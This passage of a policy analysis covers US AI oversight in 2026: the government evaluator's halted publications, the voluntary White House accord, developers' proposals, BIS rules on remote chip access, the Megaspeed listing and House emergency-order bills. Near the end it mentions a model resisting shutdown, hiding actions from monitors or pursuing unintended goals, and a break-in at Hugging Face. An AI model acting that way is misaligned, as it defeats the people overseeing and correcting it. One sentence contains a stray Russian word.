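Unnamed people also said that in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the unit to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the order into effect. The unit went on testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order had assigned the unit's work to a new group, and saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluations. The White House replied that many agencies contribute to its AI policy and work closely together.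 The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found in November that the unit was still not publishing its research, which is harder to justify than a pause of a few weeks to agree on what was safe to publish.

Without published reports like the one on DeepSeek, a developer cannot tell whether the unit gave a competitor's model the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. These choices matter more now that many models work as agents, which carry out many steps without supervision. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote a recent paper on evaluating agents, told the AP that older methods check only whether an agent completed its task, such as booking the correct flight. An examiner who does not read every step can miss a serious mistake. No standard process for such tests exists yet, so two examiners acting in good faith could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

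The AP also reported, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, that officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The replacement director appointed in April had resigned after a few months, and the head of the unit's parent institute was running the unit as acting director.

There is a case for the new arrangement. A small unit inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, and a national security memo in June discussed AI threats without including it. If its staff report to people close to the president, their warnings may reach him before he decides on a release. The unit may also get more money, which it needs because its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

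The White House could soften or withhold findings to suit a company it likes, or emphasise those that hurt one it dislikes. The AP's reporting does not show that this has happened. An informal arrangement makes such interference harder to discover, because it may leave no record of who saw a draft and asked for changes. The unit could be both influential and independent if its director had a fixed term and it published its results after a set delay, whatever officials thought of them, but in November it had neither protection.

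Other appointments make neutrality harder to demonstrate. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force told developers to report incidents. According to public reports, the August framework had left that subject out. The force also includes Emil Michael, who represented the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and wrote the memo calling the company a risk. He may be able to treat Anthropic fairly, but the company has an obvious reason to ask that someone else handle its incident reports.

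### The accord of 29 September

While the government's own evaluator stayed silent, the White House turned to evaluators that companies would hire themselves. On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
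2. Internal team. A team in the company checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Outside evaluator. The company works with an independent auditor or evaluator, who makes the same checks.
4. Board committee. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding, but a company that ignores it commits no offence. The AP notes that the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, in early December the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said they wanted the independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

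Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a conservative opinion column, argues that the accord was the right first step because agencies take years to write rules for a technology that changes in months. The accord also leaves officials with little discretion, because the government does not issue a pass or a fail that it could use to favour a company.

But the accord moves the discretion to the companies, because it names no common auditor or testing method. Alder could hire a strict evaluator and Birch a lenient one, and their reports would not be comparable. The AP points out that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can drop them, which gives an evaluator a commercial reason to avoid offending its client. The signatories will also meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Smaller developers did not sign, so their competitors may write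 the standards that customers and insurers later expect from everyone.

### OpenAI's case for mandatory rules

OpenAI has asked for more government involvement than the accord provides. In June it published a policy paper calling for a stronger CAISI with more money and responsibilities. One of its executives said the company would press for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, because no developer should make such decisions alone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, written after the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

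To set those thresholds, it suggested using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(yₜ))

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(yₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. If everyone used the same text and divided it into tokens the same way, a regulator could calculate perplexity without considering who built the model, much as customs officers can calculate a chip's TPP. But perplexity measures general ability, not danger, and post-training can teach a model to write attack programs without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that applying such standards will require some judgement.

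As safety policy, the proposal addresses a real problem. A developer that pauses to fix its safeguards loses time while its competitors continue, and OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost". If a rule required everyone to meet the same standard, a cautious company would fall less far behind its competitors, as when officials hold both Alder and Birch. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

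The same proposal can also be read as self-interested. Just Security argues that such cooperation gives the leading companies legitimacy from the state while keeping potential competitors out. OpenAI already has a working relationship with the unit it wants to strengthen, and it can pay for evaluations that a start-up would struggle to afford. It would also prefer a civilian evaluator it knows to security agencies that might delay its releases. Its choice of perplexity as a measure could favour whichever company is best at lowering perplexity at a given level of risk.

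Both readings can be true, and the details of a law would show which matters more. A high threshold, public tests and free evaluations for small developers would protect the public without doing much for OpenAI's market position. If competitors had to pay their own compliance costs and were judged by a body that OpenAI had helped to design, the law would strengthen OpenAI's position without doing much to protect the public.

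Anthropic's proposals raise the same question. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wanted a power to block training or use when a model's abilities exceeded its safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules, which is hard to explain as self-protection. But he also proposed tighter controls on chips and distillation, which would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Another proposal was a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a highly capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days on its own, as one would expect from a company that believes in the delay but does not want to be the only one waiting that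 long.

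## November 2026: limits on remote access to chips and the dispute over Megaspeed

Shortly before Amodei asked Congress for tighter chip controls at the end of November, BIS extended the existing controls to chips that Chinese companies rent. The earlier rules dealt mainly with where a seller shipped a chip and which company bought it, so a developer in Hangzhou that could not lawfully buy a thousand H100s could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet.

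The October 2023 rule required a licence for advanced chips shipped to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover selling such a company the use of the chips. BIS's earlier advice on cloud services also put the sale of computing capacity outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

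When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it told suppliers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies in rented data centres as a red flag, a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. This moved BIS slightly closer to restricting remote access, but a red flag only obliges a supplier to make enquiries.

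In further guidance on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence wherever the subsidiary was, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (2026) adds that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had until further notice. Subsidiaries therefore needed a licence to buy chips but apparently not to rent them.

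### How much compute China rents

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* takes these figures from Nikkei Asia and does not explain how they were calculated. Any such estimate depends on the stock of chips inside China, including smuggled ones and Huawei's, and on how much of each foreign data centre Chinese tenants use. Both numbers are uncertain, and the второй is usually set by private contracts. Counts of chips by location don't measure this use. The survey by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, for example, would count a cluster in Malaysia as Malaysia's, whoever rented it.

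If the estimate is right, losing all rented compute at the end of 2026 would leave China with three-quarters of its total. The loss for frontier developers could be greater, because data centres abroad can offer newer chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from China. Even if he is right, the companies could have either rented the chips abroad or used smuggled ones.

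### The licence for data centres

BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November. It took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows the data centre will give certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

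Dividing the limit by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide 757 H100s without reaching the limit, and the 758th takes it over. With newer hardware the number is much smaller, as National Law Review calculates:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
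| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy more than twice as much each year as a small order. The new limit also applies to the combined capacity of "linked data centres", which share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a cluster between two buildings.

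Law firms describe the count slightly differently. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to track the compute they give each group of related customers. WilmerHale describes the total as the combined access that all covered companies receive. A data centre that rented 400 H100s to Alibaba and 400 to Tencent would exceed the limit under WilmerHale's reading but not under Katten's.

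The rule also applies if a non-Chinese tenant, such as a Singaporean company, uses the compute to train a model for a Chinese company or to provide one with models. Read literally, this could include an American developer that serves Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary from rented chips in Europe, if it uses enough of them. The rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so the same developer could serve Alibaba from Texas, and a Chinese company could even rent chips there itself. That is a large gap if the aim is to limit Chinese compute, though American officials can monitor and shut down a data centre in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia.

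### Knowing the customer's customers

In export law, a supplier "knows" of a restricted use if it is aware of a high probability of that use. To show that it did not know, a chip supplier must now obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

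This makes shell companies less useful to smugglers. It also lets Nvidia and server makers see who rents compute from whom, a commercial version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect. A small operator may have to show its customer list to a supplier that also sells to its largest competitor.

If a data centre starts providing Chinese companies with compute above the limit after the chips are sold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that requires permission, even if the operator played no part in importing the chips. Operators that already provide "significant" compute to such companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't define "significant", although BIS seems to have the 12 million limit in mind.

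Officials will decide applications case by case, so two Malaysian operators with similar Chinese customers could get different answers, as exporters could under the H200 policy. The rule also lets BIS impose the requirement on individual companies through is-informed letters, which it had used against Nvidia and Anthropic.

Officials start from a presumption of denial if Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary applies to buy the chips, but they review the application case by case if a local company wants to buy them and rent them to the subsidiary. This difference is also odd, but there is a security reason for it, since a local operator can cut off a tenant but not an owner.

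### Five countries, and an exemption for American companies

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers chips more likely to be diverted from these countries than from others. In deciding applications, officials will consider US security, the destination country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Applicants cannot control the last two. BIS can add other countries, and The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that countries that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions.

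Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the parties, products, quantities and TPP to BIS each month. Suppose an American and a Japanese company build identical data centres in Malaysia, with the same guards and customer checks. Both could have sought universal approval under the Diffusion Rule, but under the new rule only the Japanese company needs a licence for its chips.

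BIS can argue that an American company answers directly to American courts and is easier to punish. But it could have asked the Japanese company for the same monthly reports, and Japan was one of the 18 countries that the US government had trusted with unlimited chips in January 2025. This is the weakest part of the rule on the test of like cases. The advantage for American companies is limited, however, because the control on data centres has no exception for American operators. Microsoft can import chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP there.

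The United Arab Emirates again gets separate treatment. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports a new licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for transactions in which every party has advance approval. This fits the system of negotiated access that began with the 2025 campus agreement.

### Recommender systems and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The control on data centres exempts compute used only for a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks or suggests products, services or content and cannot generate anything new. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption mostly benefits online retailers and social media companies, including some of the Chinese companies the rule is aimed at. Ranking videos does not help to train a frontier model, so the exemption is consistent with the rule's purpose as long as the chips are used for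 nothing else. But the same chips could train a language model at night, and BIS would rely on the operator to detect it.

The exemption may also be less secure than it looks. Katten found that it conflicts with the rule's preamble, which gives operators serving recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence. Until BIS resolves the conflict, officials could cite either passage.

The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups, its control on model weights and its approval scheme for data-centre operators. BIS had never enforced these provisions, so the repeal changes little in practice, but it completes the move away from published quotas. Brazil would have had a fixed allowance under the Diffusion Rule, whereas its companies must now apply for licences without knowing how much compute officials are willing to approve.

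### A new reading of the 2023 rule

BIS also claims in the preamble that much of this was already unlawful. It now says the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule always covered not only direct sales but also indirect purchases by Chinese companies and shipments to data centres where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute. It advises anyone who broke the rule to report the violation voluntarily.

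This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice on computing services, or with its decision in 2025 to call training for Chinese companies a red flag. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the agency power over remote access. The House has passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the new rule. BIS's best argument is that it still regulates the chips, and that a licence to ship a chip can depend on what the recipient will do with it. The argument is weaker for an operator that obtained its chips lawfully years ago and has since changed only its customers.

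If BIS's reading is right, some suppliers and operators may have broken the law since 2023 without knowing it. Officials could then pursue one company and ignore another that did the same thing. A company that had relied on the old advice would have a good defence, but it would have to pay lawyers to argue it.

### Who gains, who loses and how governments replied

American cloud companies gain the most in Southeast Asia, because they can still import chips freely while local competitors wait for licences. Data centres in the United States may gain customers too. Huawei gains if Chinese developers turn to its chips. Local operators lose, especially those with mainly Chinese tenants, and so do their lenders. Nvidia loses some sales, although customers from other countries may use some of the capacity.

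The rule is also meant to stop Chinese companies from having foreign plants make chips they have designed. It requires a licence for certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless they are already approved.

Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the wider controversy by saying that the country welcomed data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", and that it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips. The trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Singapore confirmed it was investigating possible false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. It also complained that the United States had given it "limited" help despite repeated requests to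 the FBI and the Justice Department.

US officials suspect that a former Megaspeed executive spied for China. Beijing called the accusation groundless but is not known to have responded to the rule.

### Megaspeed and the power not to act

The rule followed months of argument inside the administration about Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Officials can favour a company by not bringing a case against it. An applicant who is refused a licence can complain about the decision, but a competitor harmed when officials don't bring a case may not know there was one. If Megaspeed was diverting chips, operators that turned away suspicious customers were losing business to it while officials delayed.

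Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity and took some of their assets as security, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. A person familiar with the matter said such arrangements were common in the industry, and the payment does not in itself suggest smuggling.

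The official account comes mainly from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) summarises. Reports of resistance within Commerce rely on unnamed officials:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation of Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed | Joint statement |
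| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; US and Singaporean officers inspect its sites | Joint statement |
| After June 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Joint statement |
| Autumn 2025 | Other officials begin to press Commerce to act | Unnamed officials |
| May, August and 5 November 2026 | Trump approves action against suspected diversion | Unnamed officials |
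| 13 November 2026 | Bessent criticises Commerce on television | On the record |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List | Public notice |

Bessent said the Treasury, the State and Defence Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He also said Trump had made it clear that China should get no Nvidia chips above the H100. That seems inconsistent with Trump's decision in December 2025 to let China buy the H200.

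Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders* relays Axios' account of the meeting on 5 November. Lutnick reportedly warned that the restrictions could start a trade war, and Trump told officials to go ahead. Lutnick then proposed to draw up options, while the others insisted that the president had already decided. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick. When BIS issued the remote access rule eleven days after the meeting, it announced that the text was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, so the wording suggests that the dispute was real.

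Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of illegal exports, and it has since promised to cooperate with the US government. It also hired an American law firm to inventory its chips, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Commerce Secretary Reportedly Blocked Crackdown on Suspected Nvidia Chip Smuggling*.

### Diplomacy, weak enforcement or deference to Nvidia

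Trump suggested on 16 November that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it". The pattern of listings supports this explanation. The Business Times' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* notes that Commerce halted additions to the Entity List in October 2025, the month of the truce with China, and that the gap was the longest in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding back listings of DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies for the same diplomatic reason.

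If so, Megaspeed got the same treatment as many companies with no known link to Nvidia, which is evidence against favouritism. It still fared better than similar companies that Commerce had listed before the truce. The diplomatic explanation also does not easily account for Trump's reported approvals. A president may put good relations with Beijing ahead of a listing, but if Trump decided the opposite three times, Lutnick's worry about a trade war was no reason to wait. Perhaps Trump's instructions were less definite than Bessent's allies remember.

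BIS was also poorly equipped to enforce its rules. Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025) described the agency as nearly paralysed in August 2025. It had lost staff, and an official called its licence backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Commerce replied that BIS was no longer rubber-stamping applications. Singapore's complaint about American help also supports this explanation, because it concerned the FBI and the Justice Department, and Lutnick has no authority over either.

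A lack of staff can explain a slow investigation, but it explains less well why Commerce did not list Megaspeed sooner. Several departments reportedly favoured listing the company by 2026, and Commerce did so ten days after Bessent complained. The criminal case might better explain the delay, since prosecutors sometimes ask other agencies not to alert a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation because investigators had visited its sites in June 2025.

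The evidence of deference to Nvidia is mostly evidence of contact between the company and officials. Press reports describe a close relationship between Lutnick and Huang, and Rhodium Group repeated a report that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. According to the joint statement, the Justice Department had taken over, which would be an innocent reason for such a pause. Nvidia also chose to stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, which weakens the theory because the company then had few direct sales left to protect.

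Nvidia did have a larger interest in avoiding limits on rented compute, because rented compute sustained demand for its chips across Southeast Asia. It also had reason to fear questions about a company it had designated an official partner. Bessent asked on television whether Nvidia had known its customer, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

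Based on the public evidence, diplomacy explains the most, especially the general halt in listings. The other explanations could also hold, since an overstretched agency whose head wanted to avoid a quarrel with China would have been receptive to a company asking for patience. Records of when Nvidia contacted officials, and of what those officials did next, would be the best test of whether Nvidia got anything that companies without such access did not.

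Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, noticed that Commerce had left "Footnote 4" out of the listing. This designation extends a listing to many goods made abroad with American technology, and McGuire said Commerce had used it for Chinese companies that it listed over access to advanced AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they come from, so the omission matters mainly for weaker processors and networking equipment. The omission could be a drafting error or a deliberate concession. Malaysia said it would advise its data centres not to serve the seven companies, which could hurt Megaspeed more than the omission helps it.

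### First signs of effect

A week after the rule took effect, most of the evidence about its impact on Chinese developers was forecasts. Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026, although better safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model. A person familiar with its plans told Reuters that the limits on rented compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. Moonshot's warning of a year or more between major releases assumes that it loses all access to compute abroad, but the rule allows rentals below the limit and, with a licence, above it.

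Chinese developers are also adapting. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times that size. DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, mostly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still depend on Nvidia's software for most training, so they may find it harder to switch.

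Rental prices fell only slightly. On one index, the price of an hour on a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. The expected loss of Chinese customers may have contributed, and some Asian data centres were already approaching American clients to replace them. But new chips also come onto the market every month, and the 90-day deadline for existing contracts had only just begun to run.

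## Proposed safeguards against selective use

By late November 2026, officials had restricted two of Anthropic's models by private letter and had put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after inspecting its sites. They did not have to explain in either case how they had treated similar companies. Members of Congress, developers and policy groups have proposed ways to require such explanations, but most of these proposals are not yet law.

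### Published thresholds

The export regulations already offer an alternative to a private letter. Category 0Y521 temporarily covers items that BIS wants to control before it settles on a permanent rule. BIS publishes a technical description, and anyone exporting an item that fits it needs a licence. The listing expires after a year unless BIS extends it. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the category for AI models once it has identified the technical parameters of concern, so that every developer would know the threshold.

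BIS has used this category for AI software before. In January 2020 it listed software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada. The description named no company. A similar listing for models would stop officials from choosing a company by name, but they would still choose the parameters and decide each licence application. They could also set the parameters to fit one product, much as BIS set its 2026 chip limit to fit products the president had already approved. A listing would not settle whether using a model through an API is an export.

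Officials have two good reasons to prefer a private letter. It can go out within hours, whereas a 0Y521 listing needs a technical definition and the agreement of the Defence and State Departments. A published description of a dangerous ability may tell attackers what to look for. Speed justifies a letter for a few weeks, after which BIS could publish a general control or let the letter lapse. BIS could avoid informing attackers by setting the published control's threshold as a score on a classified test. Publishing a control would also force officials to decide what they require.

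Two House bills introduced on 23 July 2026 would put thresholds in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Class of developer | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
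|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each model, report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and have it audited every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuous review by a licensed verifier |

Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. This would prevent them from widening the law to catch a critic, but also from extending it to an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3, however dangerous it proved.

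The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), proposed by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, gives officials more discretion. It covers systems whose training compute would cost over $100 million at current cloud prices, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update both definitions annually, considering any factor its Secretary found relevant. Coverage would also change with cloud prices, even without an update. If prices halved, a model trained with $150 million of compute would count as a $75 million model and no longer be covered.

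### Exemptions, licences and payments

Written criteria for trusted partners could resemble the standards BIS published for data-centre operators under the Diffusion Rule. If a developer could safely serve only 20 partners, officials would still have to choose among qualified applicants, but on stated grounds. Neither House bill contains such criteria. The Frontier Act might even extend the present practice, because its emergency orders can restrict a model for "particular persons or categories of persons" and leave it open to others.

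The evidence for publishing licence decisions is stronger. Fotak and colleagues found that political donations had no measurable effect on exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs, for which the Commerce Department posted requests and objections online. The 2018 export law generally keeps licence files confidential, so routine publication would probably need a new law. A law Trump signed in August 2025 requires yearly reports to congressional committees on applications involving certain listed companies in China and other embargoed countries, which helps Congress but not an applicant's competitors. Exporters can fairly object that full files would reveal their customers and prices. BIS could avoid this by waiting six months and then publishing only the product, destination, dates, decision and conditions. Those details would be enough to show whether one applicant had waited three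 weeks and a similar one nine months.

Some members of Congress want to review the largest chip deals before they go ahead. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to six adversaries, including China and Russia. Congress would then have 30 days to block them by joint resolution, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. The committee approved the bill in January 2026, with support from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) adds that the approved text would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years.

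FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, notes that Congress has reviewed arms sales in the same way since 1976. That record suggests the review would disclose deals more often than it blocked them. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution, because the president can veto the resolution and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 it passed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. President Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him. His administration had also declared an emergency to skip the review period. Advance notice can still change a deal, as in 1986, when President Reagan removed Stinger missiles from a Saudi package to save the rest.

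The bill would create exceptions of its own. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that a "trusted U.S. person" could operate restricted chips abroad without certain licences if the hardware stayed under American ownership and control. This would write into law an advantage for American companies like the one BIS created for Southeast Asia in November.

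Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi proposed a stricter rule in August 2025. According to Congress.wiki's summary, his bill would bar shipments of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Department cleared them and Congress passed a resolution allowing them, with narrow exceptions such as humanitarian use. An official acting alone could then no longer favour an exporter. But BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year under its January 2026 rule, and Congress would probably find time for only a few. The exporters with the best lobbyists would have the best chance of approval, so the bill might move favouritism to Congress instead of reducing it.

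The existing ban on licence fees did not prevent the H20 arrangement or the H200 duty. A stronger ban would cover anything of value that the government received because it granted a licence. The law could also require customs to refund the duty on re-exported chips, as customs does for many other goods. The government would lose revenue and a bargaining tool, but it could still impose conditions that reduce the risk, such as inspections.

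Recusal is harder to enforce for the most senior officials. Criminal law bars most federal officials from decisions that affect their own finances, but it exempts the president and doesn't cover interests held only by an official's adult children. Congress could require officials, including the president, to disclose any relevant family interest before the government grants a large licence. It could also assign decisions to an official whom the recusal law covers. The Frontier Act does this by giving the Commerce Secretary final authority over emergency orders, though a president can still dismiss an uncooperative Secretary.

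### Orders against a single company

The two July bills differ most in how they would control an emergency order:

| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already occurred outside testing |
| Reasons | Preliminary basis at first, full written finding for a final order | A report to Congress, with no deadline |
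| Expiry | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 days for a final one, renewable | None |
| Appeal to the department | Decision within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Decision within 5 days, and silence counts as refusal |
| Court review | Only after a final order | Petition within 60 days of the order |
| Publication | Final orders, with redactions | Not required |

Under the Frontier Act, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order. If the danger was too urgent for that, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing. Every order would have to describe what created the risk, set a timetable, and state the conditions for lifting it. Congress would receive a copy within three days. At a hearing, the department would have to show the developer all the information it had relied on and prove its case. It could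 not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

These protections are substantial, but the timetable leaves a gap. If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 September, the developer can ask for a hearing until 11 September, and the Secretary has until 11 October to decide. The order lapses by 16 October. If the Secretary lets it lapse without issuing a final order, no court can review whether it was arbitrary. A top model typically has a seven-week lead, so an official could use a 45-day order to deprive a developer of nearly all that lead without defending the decision before a judge. The bill preserves constitutional challenges to the law itself, but it does not clearly preserve a claim that the Secretary used the law to punish a critic.

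The Secretary could also appoint the officer who conducts the hearing. Aviation law has a better model, in which a separate agency hears the challenge. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends a company's certificate in an emergency, the company has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding before the National Transportation Safety Board, which must answer within five days. The Kill Switch Act uses the same two time limits but sends the challenge to the department that issued the order.

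Another weakness of the Frontier Act is that it does not require the Secretary to test competing models. The Secretary must base a finding on a technical assessment if the department has published methods for one, but the department need not publish any. A developer could argue that its model gives attackers nothing new if a competitor's gives the same help. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the bill expressly excludes only information publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A sentence requiring the Secretary to list comparable models and say why the order did not cover them would apply the test of like cases directly.

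The bill's most ambitious clause would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue at once over an action that bypassed the procedure. But the clause applies only if catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so officials could try to avoid it by citing a different reason. The Center for American Progress's proposal would close this gap by requiring disclosure and court review for every federal restriction on a model, whatever law officials use and whether or not the weights are public.

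The Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger. It requires that an incident has already occurred outside testing, such as a model resisting shutdown, concealing its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also count. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the break-in at Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, might not have qualified because it began in an evaluation. Requiring an actual incident prevents officials from acting on suspicion alone, even when the suspicion is well founded.

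Once an incident has occurred, officials would have wide discretion. The bill says that the response must be proportionate, but an order could last indefinitely and cut off individual accounts that the Secretary thought risky. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that such a power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He also feared that developers would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Lieu replies that the government needs clear authority and a process to shut down a dangerous model. The events of June partly support him, because officials had no such process and used export law instead.

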